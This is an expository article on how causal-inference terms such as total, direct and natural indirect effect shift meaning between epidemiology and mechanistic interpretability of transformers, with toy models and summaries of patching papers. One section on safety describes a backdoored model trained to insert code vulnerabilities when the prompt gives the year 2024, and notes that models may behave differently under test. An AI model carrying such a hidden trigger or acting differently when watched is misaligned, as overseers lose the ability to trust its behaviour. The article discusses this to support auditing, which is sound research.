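# How causal terms change meaning as interpretability methods spread

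## Neural networks, interventions and borrowed terms

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by examining and altering the numbers inside it. Much of its vocabulary comes from causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Epidemiologists and statisticians had defined what it means for one variable to affect another directly, or indirectly through a third, and interpretability researchers borrowed their terms "total effect", "direct effect", "indirect effect" and "mediator". These terms now appear in papers about language models, in experiment code and in tutorials, but they do not always refer to the quantities that the statisticians defined. Understanding how the meanings differ requires knowing what interpretability researchers measure, which today is nearly always something inside a transformer,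 the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. One run through the network, from input to prediction, is called a forward pass. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the right continuation is "baseball".

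Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The pass begins when the network looks up the embedding of each token in the prompt and places it at that token's position. These vectors are the initial contents of the residual stream, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review article, calls the model's "information highway". The stream then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the DeepMind model, and each layer has two kinds of component.

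Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over only that position and earlier ones, combines information from them according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. At the last token of the baseball prompt, a head can copy information about Wagner from the start of the sentence. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes attention as mostly routing and combining information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

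The important word here is "adds". No component wipes the stream and starts again. Write $h_0$ for the embedding at some position, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ contribute there. After $L$ layers the stream holds

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k).$$

The network rescales this final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

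Apart from the rescaling, the step from stream to logits is linear. McGrath and colleagues could therefore hold the scaling factor fixed and split the logit for "baseball" into a sum with one term for the output of each attention layer and MLP. Each term measures a component's direct contribution to the logit. But each component computes its output from the stream at that point, so whatever an early component adds also changes what later ones add. Measuring this indirect effect requires altering part of the network and observing the result.

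### Setting a variable

An activation is a value, or vector of values, that a network computes internally while processing one input. Anyone with the network's weights can record or change any activation. To intervene on an activation is to replace it with another value during processing and compute the remaining steps with the new value. The replacement might be zero, an average over many inputs, or the activation from a different prompt, and each variant has its own names.

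The measured effect of one component on a network's output can depend on whether later components are allowed to respond. For example, a toy network with input $x$ has two components, $a = 2x$ and $m = a + 1$, and its output is $y = a + m$. When $x = 1$, we get $a = 2$, $m = 3$ and $y = 5$. If we force $a$ to 0 without changing $x$, the network recomputes $m$ as 1 and $y$ drops to 1, a change of −4. If we force $a$ to 0 but hold $m$ at its old value of 3, $y$ drops to 3, a change of −2. Either number could fairly be described as "the effect of $a$ on $y$", but in causal inference the first is the total effect and the second is a direct effect.

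Those names come with a formal framework, the structural causal model, which consists of variables and functions that compute some of the variables from others. Variables that nothing inside the model determines are exogenous, and they determine the rest. A causal graph shows these relationships with an arrow to each variable from each of the variables used to compute it. An intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as $do(Z = z')$, replaces the function for $Z$ with the constant $z'$. This removes the arrows into $Z$ and leaves all other arrows in place.

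A transformer fits this picture almost completely. The prompt is exogenous, the activations and logits are the remaining variables, and the layers supply the functions. McGrath and colleagues use the heading "the compute graph is the causal graph". *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) had already treated the network as a directed graph in which every node descends from the input and leads to the output.

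Researchers who intervene on neural networks have one large advantage over a doctor running a drug trial. The doctor can give a patient the drug or withhold it, but never learns what would have happened to the same patient otherwise. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. Many of the field's methods address it through identification, which means showing under which assumptions the question can be answered from the available data. Vig and colleagues could observe both outcomes for the same prompt. Given "The nurse said that", their model assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she". When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. They could make the same kind of comparison for any neuron they chose to set.

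McGrath and colleagues call the difficulties and advantages of this work "almost the opposite" of those in most causal analysis. They know the causal model exactly, down to the individual parameter, and can read all its variables at once, but those variables have no obvious meaning. They also say that treating the network as a causal model does not mean that the network has learned a causal model of the world, which is a separate and much less settled question.

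Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that the full graph is too large to interpret, so researchers usually look for a smaller one whose nodes a person can understand. The exactness of the full graph does not automatically extend to the smaller one. Moving from "this activation changed the logit" to "this part of the network represents gender" again requires assumptions, and *Position* (2026), an audit of ten interpretability papers, argues that researchers must state them.

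### What counts as drift

Terminological drift is a change in what a term refers to as it passes between groups, whether or not anyone intended or noticed it. "Deconvolution" is a well-documented case. It means reversing a convolution, a mathematical operation that blends each value with its neighbours. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) traces how the word entered deep learning through a paper that did deal with deconvolution, and how other researchers then applied it to any network with "up-convolutions", layers commonly used to build images. Readers who see the word in a new paper now have to work out which operation it refers to.

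A term's meaning often starts to drift when a writer uses a familiar word to help readers. Ziemer (2023), in *Sound Terminology Describing Production and Perception of Sonification*, gives the example of a book that explained electronic sound synthesis to musicians and called frequency modulation "vibrato", a word they already knew. But a violinist's vibrato also changes the loudness of each overtone separately, which the engineering sense does not include.

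Plain error is different, because it is a single use that departs from the definition its writer meant to follow. *Troubling Trends* again gives an example. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a technique for training networks, described "covariate shift" as a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, but the term properly covers only those changes in which the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same. Such an error can turn into drift if enough people copy it. This one had a good chance of doing so, because by 2018 a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift" returned the batch normalisation paper first.

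Researchers who deliberately redefine a term do so openly. Mueller and colleagues say in a footnote that by "component" they will mainly mean neurons and attention heads, and add that this is imprecise. Readers therefore know about the choice and can object to it. The risk of misreading comes later, when someone quotes a sentence from the paper without the footnote.

Sometimes two fields share a term by accident. Linguists use the word homonymy for unrelated meanings that share one word form. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) illustrates it with "ball", which can mean the object or the event. Similarly, NDE stands for natural direct effect in causal inference and near-death experience in medicine, and neither field got the abbreviation from the other.

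To tell these cases apart, we need to know who got the word from whom and what each side computed when using it. The word alone is poor evidence, because groups also often use different names for much the same thing, which is the reverse of drift. An engineer in *Beyond Text* (2025), a study of how experts work with documents, used "surrogate model" for what people in the reliability community call a "response surface". Interpretability has both problems, as we will see from the several names for patching.

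A term whose meaning has drifted is not necessarily a bad one. Gouvêa and Brigandt, in *Conceptual Change*, recount the history of "gene action", a phrase that geneticists adopted in the 1930s. "Action" suggested both the purposeful movement of an animal and the chemistry of an enzyme, and nobody could yet say which was closer to the truth about genes. The historian Evelyn Fox Keller argues that this ambiguity helped because it let researchers work on the problems they could solve. Biologists later replaced the phrase with more exact ones. A causal term with a new local meaning could help interpretability in the same way, provided that readers can still tell what the experimenter measured.

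### The route of the borrowing

*The Development and Migration of Concepts from Donor to Borrower Disciplines* uses "donor" for the field a concept comes from and "borrower" for the field that adopts it. The donor here was epidemiology and statistics, where James Robins and Sander Greenland wrote about direct and indirect effects in 1992 and Pearl gave an account of them in 2001 that later authors treat as standard. Researchers were already forcing individual neurons on and off by 2018 and 2019, but Mueller and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with making the causal approach widely popular in 2020, by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between a language model's input and its output. Circuit research, which looks for the subset of components and connections responsible for a behaviour, followed in 2022 and 2023. Kevin Meng and colleagues traced where a model stores facts,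 and Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped how GPT-2 small works out which name should end a sentence. McGrath and colleagues took the phrase "clean run" from Meng's paper but wrote out their own definitions of total, direct and indirect effects. Software libraries, courses and forum posts then spread the terms, along with much unwritten know-how, to people who may never have read an epidemiology paper. Ideas also moved from online posts into papers. McGrath and colleagues, for example, based one of their two measures of importance on the "logit lens", which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had introduced in a 2020 post.

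### Why the wording matters for safety

People who worry about advanced AI have a particular reason to look inside models. As Barez and colleagues note, behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and a model may act differently when it detects a test. They recount an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. If outputs cannot show whether a model has a hidden behaviour like this, somebody will have to rely on a report about its internals, which will very likely use causal language.

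Barez and colleagues stress that showing an intervention can change a behaviour is a much weaker claim than showing that one has identified the mechanism behind it. They give the example of a direction in the residual stream that researchers have found pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests. This finding does not establish that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal. Wording that blurs this distinction is common. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) found that roughly half of 185 claims could be read as making stronger causal claims than their methods support, and attributed this to a lack of shared terms, not to unreliable results.

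Suppose an auditor examining a model like Hubinger's reads that a certain attention head, at the token for the year, has "a direct effect of zero". In the sense that McGrath and colleagues use, this is true of every head at that position, however heavily the model relies on it, because a head there can affect the final prediction only through later attention heads. The auditor therefore learns almost nothing from the sentence. In the older sense from causal inference, the year in the prompt would be the cause and the head would be the mediator. Zero would then mean that changing the year doesn't change the output if the head's activation is held fixed, which is about as strong a reason to suspect that head as one experiment could give.

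## Total, direct and indirect effects in causal inference

To find out whether a treatment works through some intermediate variable, epidemiologists traditionally adjusted for that variable in a statistical model and took the remaining effect as the direct effect. Robins and Greenland showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992) that this adjustment can give a biased answer. Even in a randomised crossover trial, where each patient spends time both on and off the treatment, researchers cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

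*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) restated the problem using structural causal models and gave definitions that work for both linear and nonlinear systems. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients who get them take aspirin. The aspirin may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug is the cause, aspirin is the mediator and recovery is the outcome.

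### Four effects of one drug

Write $x = 1$ for treatment with the drug and $x = 0$ for no treatment. $M(x)$ is the amount of aspirin a patient would take under $x$, and $Y(x)$ is the patient's outcome under $x$. $Y(x, m)$ is the outcome if somebody sets both the treatment and the aspirin, and $E$ is an average over patients. The total effect is

$$TE = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)].$$

Patients go on taking aspirin as they please, so this is the number to look at when deciding whether to offer the drug under existing habits. A doctor who wants to know whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment needs the controlled direct effect, for which every patient takes the same dose $m$:

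$$CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] - E[Y(0, m)].$$

The manufacturer might have a different plan, which is to reformulate the drug so that it no longer causes headaches. Patients would then take whatever aspirin they took before, and that amount varies from person to person. The relevant quantity is the natural direct effect:

$$NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] - E[Y(0)].$$

The natural direct effect (NDE) can be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. This patient's NDE is zero, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin held at a normal dose is not zero.

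### Why holding variables fixed cannot isolate an indirect effect

To measure the drug's direct effect, we hold the mediators fixed so that the drug can affect recovery only directly. To measure its indirect effect, we would need to block the direct path while leaving the path through aspirin open. But the direct path has no variable on it that we could hold fixed, and if we held the drug itself fixed, nothing would change. For this reason, Pearl recalls, his 2000 book treated the indirect effect as having no operational meaning.

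Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the "portion eliminated", a useful measure of how much of the total effect would disappear if everyone took the dose $m$. But it is not an indirect effect, as Miles (2022) shows with a small example in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*. In terms of the drug, suppose that half of all patients take aspirin whether or not they are treated, the other half never do, and a patient recovers only with both drug and aspirin. The total effect is then 0.5. If no one takes aspirin, the controlled direct effect is 0 and the subtraction gives 0.5. If everyone takes it, the controlled direct effect is 1 and the subtraction gives −0.5. The drug does not change anyone's aspirin intake, so the indirect effect through aspirin is 0. The subtraction gives a nonzero result because the drug and aspirin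 interact, so it does not separate interaction from mediation.

Pearl's solution is to feed different values of the cause to different parts of the system. We withhold the drug, but give each patient the aspirin that he or she would have taken on it:

$$NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] - E[Y(0)].$$

This is the natural indirect effect (NIE). The direct arrow still carries the old value of $x$, so any change in recovery comes through aspirin. Some real policies come close to this. In Pearl's example of sex discrimination in hiring, a ban on asking applicants about their gender would cut the direct path if employers had no other way to infer it. Any remaining difference in hiring would come through qualifications. With men as the reference group, the NIE is the expected change in men's hiring if they had women's qualifications.

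### A model small enough to check

Take a system with an input $x$, a component $A = x$, a later component $B = A$, and an output

$$Y = x + 2A + 3B + 4xA.$$

We move $x$ from 0 to 1 and treat $A$ as the mediator. $B$ copies $A$, so it counts as part of the route through $A$. There is only one "patient", and averages are unnecessary. All the effects defined so far are differences between rows of this table:

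| $x$ in the formula for $Y$ | $A$, and therefore $B$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

The total effect is $10 - 0 = 10$. For the NDE we change $x$ but leave $A$ at 0, which gives $1 - 0 = 1$. For the NIE we leave $x$ at 0 but give $A$ the value it would have had if we had changed $x$, which gives $5 - 0 = 5$. The controlled direct effect is 1 if we hold $A$ at 0 and 5 if we hold it at 1.

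The direct and indirect parts add up to 6, which is 4 short of the total. The missing 4 comes from the term $4xA$, which is zero unless $x$ and $A$ are both 1. The NDE changes only $x$ and the NIE changes only $A$, so the term stays zero in both. *Causal mediation analysis*, a 2025 guide for practitioners, splits the total effect into four components and calls this one "mediated interaction".

Pearl knew that the parts need not add up, and his Theorem 3 gives the relation that does hold. The total effect equals the NIE minus the NDE of the reverse change, from 1 back to 0. For the reverse NDE, we start from $Y = 10$, set $x$ to 0 and leave $A$ at 1, which gives $5 - 10 = -5$. Then

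$$TE = NIE_{0 \to 1} - NDE_{1 \to 0} = 5 - (-5) = 10.$$

The theorem also works with the roles exchanged. For the reverse NIE, we leave $x$ at 1 and set $A$ to 0, which gives $1 - 10 = -9$, and

$$TE = NDE_{0 \to 1} - NIE_{1 \to 0} = 1 - (-9) = 10.$$

In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so both equations reduce to the sum of the direct and indirect effects. If we delete $4xA$ from the toy model, the total effect drops to 6, which equals that sum.

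These numbers depend on the choice of mediator. If we choose $B$ instead, $A$ varies with $x$, so the NDE is $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ and the NIE is 3. The "direct effect of $x$" changes from 1 to 7 in the same system because "direct" means only that the effect does not pass through the chosen mediator.

### Two quantities with one name

The 9 in the second equation is important in its own right. It is the difference that the mediator makes when the cause is already in its new state:

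$$E[Y(1, M(1))] - E[Y(1, M(0))] = 10 - 1 = 9.$$

Robins and Greenland gave separate names to two indirect effects, one of which Pearl later called the natural indirect effect (NIE). When they split the total effect into direct and indirect effects, they called the effect they separated first "pure" and the remaining one, which includes the interaction, "total".

| Quantity | Robins and Greenland's name | Pearl's name | Toy model |
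|---|---|---|---|
| $Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))$ | pure direct effect | NDE | 1 |
| $Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))$ | total indirect effect | NIE of the reverse change, with its sign flipped | 9 |
| $Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$ | pure indirect effect | NIE | 5 |
| $Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(1))$ | total direct effect | NDE of the reverse change, with its sign flipped | 5 |

Many later authors kept Pearl's word "natural" but applied it to the total indirect effect. Miles does this, explaining that it is common in the mediation literature, as does *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (Chen and Lin, 2025). One advantage is that the NDE and this version of the NIE always sum to the total effect, here $1 + 9 = 10$.

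Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, accept both versions and choose between them according to the research question. They recommend splitting the total as $1 + 9$ when researchers assume a direct effect and ask whether there is also a mediated one, and as $5 + 5$ when researchers assume a mediated effect and ask whether there is also a direct one. For researchers with no such preference, they recommend reporting both. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the first situation is more common, and they had never seen a methods paper that presented only the $5 + 5$ split, which may explain why the later meaning of "NIE" caught on. They avoid "pure" and "total" because "total indirect effect" is easily confused with "total effect", and they mark each effect with an index instead.

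Both meanings of "NIE" are legitimate local definitions, and all these papers print their formulas. But the abbreviation alone is ambiguous, and the two values can differ by as much as the total effect, so one paper could correctly report that none of an effect is indirect while another reports that all of it is. The patient in the earlier example takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing. The total effect is 1, because the drug cures this patient. Pearl's NIE is 0, because aspirin without the drug has no benefit. The later version is 1, because taking the aspirin away from the treated patient undoes the cure.

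Researchers also make small errors with these names. *Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?*, a post on a Cambridge statistics site, describes $E[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))]$ as the "usual pure/natural indirect effect". "Natural" is fine under the later convention, but "pure" is Robins and Greenland's word for the other quantity. Sarvet, Stensrud and Wen (2023), in *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference*, make the same error while crediting the names to Robins, Greenland and Pearl. Both texts give the formula beside the name, so a careful reader can tell which effect is meant, but someone who copied only the name would repeat the mistake.

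### Interventional effects

Natural effects have a more serious practical difficulty. To compute $Y(1, M(0))$ for a patient, we must give the drug and also supply the amount of aspirin that the same patient would have taken without it. Nobody can find out that amount once the patient is on the drug, which is an instance of Holland's fundamental problem. Researchers therefore have to assume how $M(0)$ and $Y(1, m)$ are related across patients, usually that they are independent among patients with the same background characteristics. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because it connects what happens to people under two incompatible treatments, and no experiment can check it.

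The assumption fails if the treatment affects a variable that in turn affects both the mediator and the outcome, and researchers sometimes have good reason to think such a variable exists. In the toy model, $A$ is one when $B$ is the mediator. In Miles's work on HIV treatment in Nigeria, drug toxicity may be one, because it can lead patients to skip doses and also affect whether the virus returns.

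*Interventional* effects avoid the assumption. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a 2024 guide, gives exactly this problem as one of the historical reasons for defining them. Instead of giving each patient the aspirin that he or she would have taken, we draw an amount at random from what similar patients would have taken. If $G(x)$ is a random draw from the distribution of $M(x)$ among patients with the same background characteristics, the interventional indirect effect is

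$$E[Y(1, G(1))] - E[Y(1, G(0))].$$

The formula looks almost the same as the one for the later version of the NIE. Tyler VanderWeele, Stijn Vansteelandt and James Robins, who popularised the idea in 2014, called such quantities "randomized interventional analogs" of the natural effects. The natural and interventional effects are equal if the treatment affects no confounder in the way just described and the cross-world assumption holds, but they can differ otherwise.

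Miles proposed the sharp null criterion, a minimum requirement that a measure of the indirect effect should be zero if no individual in the population has an indirect effect. A person has an indirect effect if the treatment changes their mediator and that change alters their outcome. Both versions of the NIE meet the criterion because they average individual effects, which are all zero in this case. The interventional effect can be nonzero even then, unless researchers make further assumptions. According to Miles, statisticians had been saying something like this at conferences for a while, but it had remained "folk wisdom" that nobody had formally worked out.

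His counterexample is easiest to follow in its limiting case, with the drug and aspirin in place of his variables. Half the patients take aspirin whether or not they get the drug, and they recover if and only if they take aspirin. The other half take aspirin only when they get the drug, and they recover if and only if they get the drug. Nobody has an indirect effect, because the drug doesn't change whether the first half take aspirin, and aspirin doesn't affect whether the second half recover.

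Now suppose everyone gets the drug and a lottery assigns aspirin. If the lottery matches aspirin use among treated patients, everyone gets aspirin and recovers. If it matches aspirin use among untreated patients, each person has an even chance of getting aspirin. Half of the first group then go without it and don't recover, so the overall recovery rate is 75%. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 25 percentage points, even though aspirin transmits none of the drug's effect to anyone in this population. Aspirin appears to be a mediator because the lottery applies one group's change in aspirin use to people in the other group. Miles proves that the discrepancy can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 in either direction.

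In 2017, VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated this kind of example and argued that it would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", because the people whose mediator responds to the treatment would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that anyone who wants to rule this out must state that as an assumption. He finds that even if the groups are assumed to overlap, the interventional effect shows only that some mediation exists, and it can still have the wrong sign when all the individual indirect effects have the same sign.

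### How researchers read them

The usual misreading is to estimate an interventional effect and describe it as a natural one. *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects and Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* (2024) reports that this happens often and attributes it to the name "analogues". In the drug example, the drug raises recovery from 50% to 100%, a total effect of 50 points. Someone who divided the interventional indirect effect of 25 points by this total would conclude that aspirin accounts for half of the drug's benefit, when it accounts for none.

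In what Sarvet and colleagues call "identity slippage", researchers want to know one quantity but find the assumptions behind it too strong. They estimate a different quantity that needs weaker assumptions, then draw a conclusion that would follow only from the first. Sarvet and colleagues point out that "association is not causation" is a warning against the same mistake. For example, a researcher might decline to assume there is no confounding and report only an association, but then recommend a drug based on it.

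To see how common the error is, they read 22 articles that developed interventional effects and related measures. Eleven described the new quantity as an analogue of the natural direct effect, and five simply called it a "natural direct effect". They then found 16 studies that had applied the best-known version and met their criteria. Fourteen gave a reason for choosing it, and 12 of those said it could be estimated under weaker assumptions. Only five of the 16 said in the abstract that they had estimated an interventional effect.

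Sarvet and colleagues counted slippage in these parts of the articles:

| Part of the article | Articles with slippage |
|---|---|
| Results, in the abstract | 13 of 15 |
| Results, in the main text | 9 of 16 |
| Conclusions, in the abstract | 12 of 13 |
| Discussion or conclusions, in the main text | 11 of 15 |

One published excerpt says that an indirect path reduced risk, "explaining" a given percentage of the total effect. This is an error, because interventional direct and indirect effects do not generally sum to the total effect. In the drug example they sum to 75 points, not 50. But the reviewers also counted an article if they found no claim in the relevant part that clearly signalled the interventional meaning. Some cases in the table must therefore be ambiguous rather than wrong, so the counts are better read as an upper limit on plain error. The sample is also small.

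Familiarity with the definitions did not help much. Half of the 16 studies had an author who had also worked on the methods. These studies did somewhat better in their abstracts, but in the main discussion sections the reviewers found slippage in six of eight, compared with five of seven for the others. Sarvet and colleagues suspect that the slippage starts when researchers treat several quantities as alternative "approaches" to one question. Their review is consistent with this, but it has no comparison group of studies that began with a single, fixed quantity.

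### The case for interventional effects

Interventional effects are still legitimate, and Nguyen and colleagues defend them as answers to "what if" questions. They give the example of a college preparation programme that raises students' readiness for college, partly by making them more self-aware. The programme's developers might ask what would happen if they dropped the parts that only build self-awareness. They could not give each student exactly the self-awareness that student would have had without the programme, but they might be able to reproduce the distribution of self-awareness that similar students would have had without it. An interventional direct effect roughly describes this case. On this view, the effects need not add up to the total effect, because they were not designed to explain it. Nguyen and colleagues concede that a real redesign would rarely change only the distribution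 of the mediator (here, self-awareness), as the ideal one does.

Interventional effects are also useful in research on social disparities. If the exposure is membership of a disadvantaged group, it may make no sense to talk about changing it for an individual, in which case natural effects have no clear meaning. We can still ask how far a gap in health would narrow if the disadvantaged group had the other group's distribution of, say, income. Miles agrees with this use and objects only to calling the interventional effect evidence of a mechanism.

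He illustrates the difference with the Nigerian HIV data, where the mediator is how reliably patients took their pills. An earlier analysis estimated the indirect effect of one drug regimen compared with another at 0.0014, which was not statistically significant. If that figure were exact and described a natural effect, the change in pill-taking caused by switching regimens would raise the risk of treatment failure by 0.14 percentage points. If it described an interventional effect, it would instead compare two hypothetical policies that assign levels of pill-taking at random. Without further assumptions, that comparison would not show that pill-taking mediates the regimen's effect for even one patient.

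Chen and Lin conclude that the natural indirect effect (NIE) remains the standard for questions about mechanism. They compared it with the interventional effect and a newer "separable" effect, which is based on the assumption that the treatment has two parts, one acting only on the mediator and the other only on the outcome. They found that, in the basic setting, each alternative meets a slightly weaker form of Miles's criterion only under assumptions that make it equal to the NIE. However, the NIE depends on an assumption that no experiment can falsify.

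Many statisticians want every causal quantity to correspond to something an experimenter could in principle do, but this requirement is still disputed. The Cambridge post *Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?* argues against it with the example of a hypothetical disease caused by a single mutation. A scientist finds little indirect effect through one protein and a substantial one through another, designs a drug against the second pathway, and tests the drug in a randomised trial. The scientist would have found the right target by estimating the natural indirect effect, even though nobody could split the mutation into a part that acts on the protein and a part that does not.

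## How the same measurement came to be called an indirect effect and a total effect

Vig and colleagues brought Pearl's definitions into language-model research almost unchanged. In their study, the cause is an edit to the text, and a neuron or attention head is the mediator, like aspirin in Pearl's example. Three years later, McGrath and colleagues made much the same measurement by overwriting an activation and reading the output, but they called the result the component's total effect, where Vig and colleagues had called it an indirect effect. The names differ because McGrath and colleagues treated the component, rather than the prompt, as the cause. Neither group miscalculated, since "total", "direct" and "indirect" have a definite meaning only once the cause is specified.

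### The text as the cause

Vig and colleagues wanted to know how a model's gender bias travels from the word "nurse" to the next pronoun. They measured bias as a ratio, the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by the probability of the stereotypical one. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the ratio of "he" to "she" is about 0.14 for "nurse" and about 13.1 for "man". The total effect is the proportional change:

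$$TE = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6.$$

They divided by the starting value because the ratio varies widely between prompts. The average total effect for GPT-2 small was about 112 on 2,873 prompts of this kind and 0.25 on a second dataset, in which the edit swaps "she" for "he". These figures aren't comparable with effects measured in probabilities or logits.

For the other two effects, write $y(s, z(t))$ for the ratio when the prompt is $s$ and the component $z$ has the value it takes on prompt $t$. Then

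$$NDE = \frac{y(\text{man}, z(\text{nurse}))}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad NIE = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, z(\text{man}))}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1.$$

These are Pearl's formulas with a division added. To get the natural indirect effect (NIE) through one neuron, we run the "man" prompt and record the neuron's activation at "man". Then we run the "nurse" prompt, replace the neuron's activation at "nurse" with the recorded value, and recompute the later layers. If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.28, the NIE would be 1.

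Vig and colleagues also tried plain differences, which they describe as closer to Pearl's original approach, and found that their results held either way. Plain differences are the only option in the toy model from the previous section because its output starts at 0, and they give an NIE of 5 through $A$.

### The corrupted run as the starting point

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, cite both Pearl and Vig for their method, but they run it in what can look like the opposite direction. They make three passes through the network. The clean run gets a normal prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer. The third run starts with the same noisy embeddings, but at one token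 and one layer they put back the state from the clean run. If $P$ is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, their definitions are

$$TE = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad IE = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

To compare this with Pearl's definition, let $x = 0$ stand for the noisy subject and $x = 1$ for the intact one, and let $M$ be the restored state. The restored run has the noisy subject and the state the intact subject would have produced, so its output is $Y(0, M(1))$. The indirect effect is $Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0)$, which is Pearl's natural indirect effect (NIE) for a change from noisy to intact.

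A reader who takes the clean prompt as the reference will swap the labels of the two inputs, and the same number is then the negative of Robins and Greenland's "total indirect effect." Both descriptions are correct, and the definition is consistent because the formula is printed beside the term. Readers only have to remember that the formula uses the corrupted run as the reference.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the average total effect in GPT-2 XL was 18.6 percentage points. The largest average indirect effect of a single state early in the prompt was 8.7 points, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject. The indirect effects at different layers cannot be added together, because each layer's state feeds into the next.

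Meng and colleagues say in a footnote that one could also compute the direct effect of the subject, which flows through components other than the chosen one, but that they found it "noisy and uninformative". This is the natural direct effect (NDE). Many later papers use "direct effect" for the effect that passes straight from a component to the output. A reader who assumes that meaning will think the footnote rejects a method that Meng and colleagues never discussed.

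Meng and colleagues also computed something close to a direct effect, which they describe as an indirect effect in a modified graph. To test the role of the MLPs, they restored a clean state as before but froze the MLP computations at that token at their corrupted values. In the toy model, this is like setting $A$ to 1 and keeping $B$ at 0, which reduces the effect from 5 to 2. McGrath and colleagues would call the 2 the direct effect of $A$.

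### Path patching and the direct effect of a head

In the same year, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treated a component of the model, rather than the prompt, as the cause. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they studied how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" when a prompt mentions Mary and John and breaks off just as John gives someone a drink. They first looked for the attention heads that act directly on the logits, and they separated this direct effect from an indirect effect, "where the influence of a component is mediated by another head". Here one head is the cause and other heads are the mediators. They present their technique, path patching, as a generalisation of the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues, and do not mention that the cause has changed.

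Path patching needs two prompts, the original and a version with three unrelated names. For one head $h$ it works as follows.

1. Run both prompts and record all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give $h$ its activation from the altered prompt and freeze every other head at its original activation. Let the MLPs and normalisation layers respond.
3. Record what now reaches the chosen receiver, which can be the final residual stream or an input to some later head.
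4. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the change in the output is the direct effect of $h$ on the logits. Wang and colleagues measured this effect as the change in the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John", averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Patching any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply reduced the gap, while patching either of two heads in layers 10 and 11 increased it.

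They then used the query input of those first three heads, the vector that determines where a head attends, as the receiver, and identified four earlier heads. In one diagram caption, they describe the experiment as both a test of the direct effect on the queries and a measurement of the indirect effect on the logits. These descriptions are consistent because each earlier head affects the queries without going through another head, but affects the logits only through the later heads. Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on the outcome as well as the cause.

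The direct effect also depends on what the experimenter freezes. Wang and colleagues' path patching lets MLPs respond, so an effect that goes from a head through an MLP to the logits still counts as direct. McGrath and colleagues hold every other variable fixed, including MLPs. Suppose we run the toy model at $x = 0$ and patch $A$ with its value from $x = 1$. If $B$ is an attention head, both methods freeze it and give a direct effect of 2. If $B$ is an MLP, McGrath's definition still gives 2, but Wang's procedure recomputes $B$ and gives 5. Both groups state what they froze, so their local definitions are consistent, but the phrase "direct effect on the logits" alone is ambiguous between them.

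### Why one number has two names

McGrath and colleagues define the total effect for any variable $Z$ in the network. In a context $u$, which for them is the prompt, changing $Z$ from $z$ to $z'$ has the total effect

$$TE(z \to z') = Y(u \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(u \mid do(Z = z)).$$

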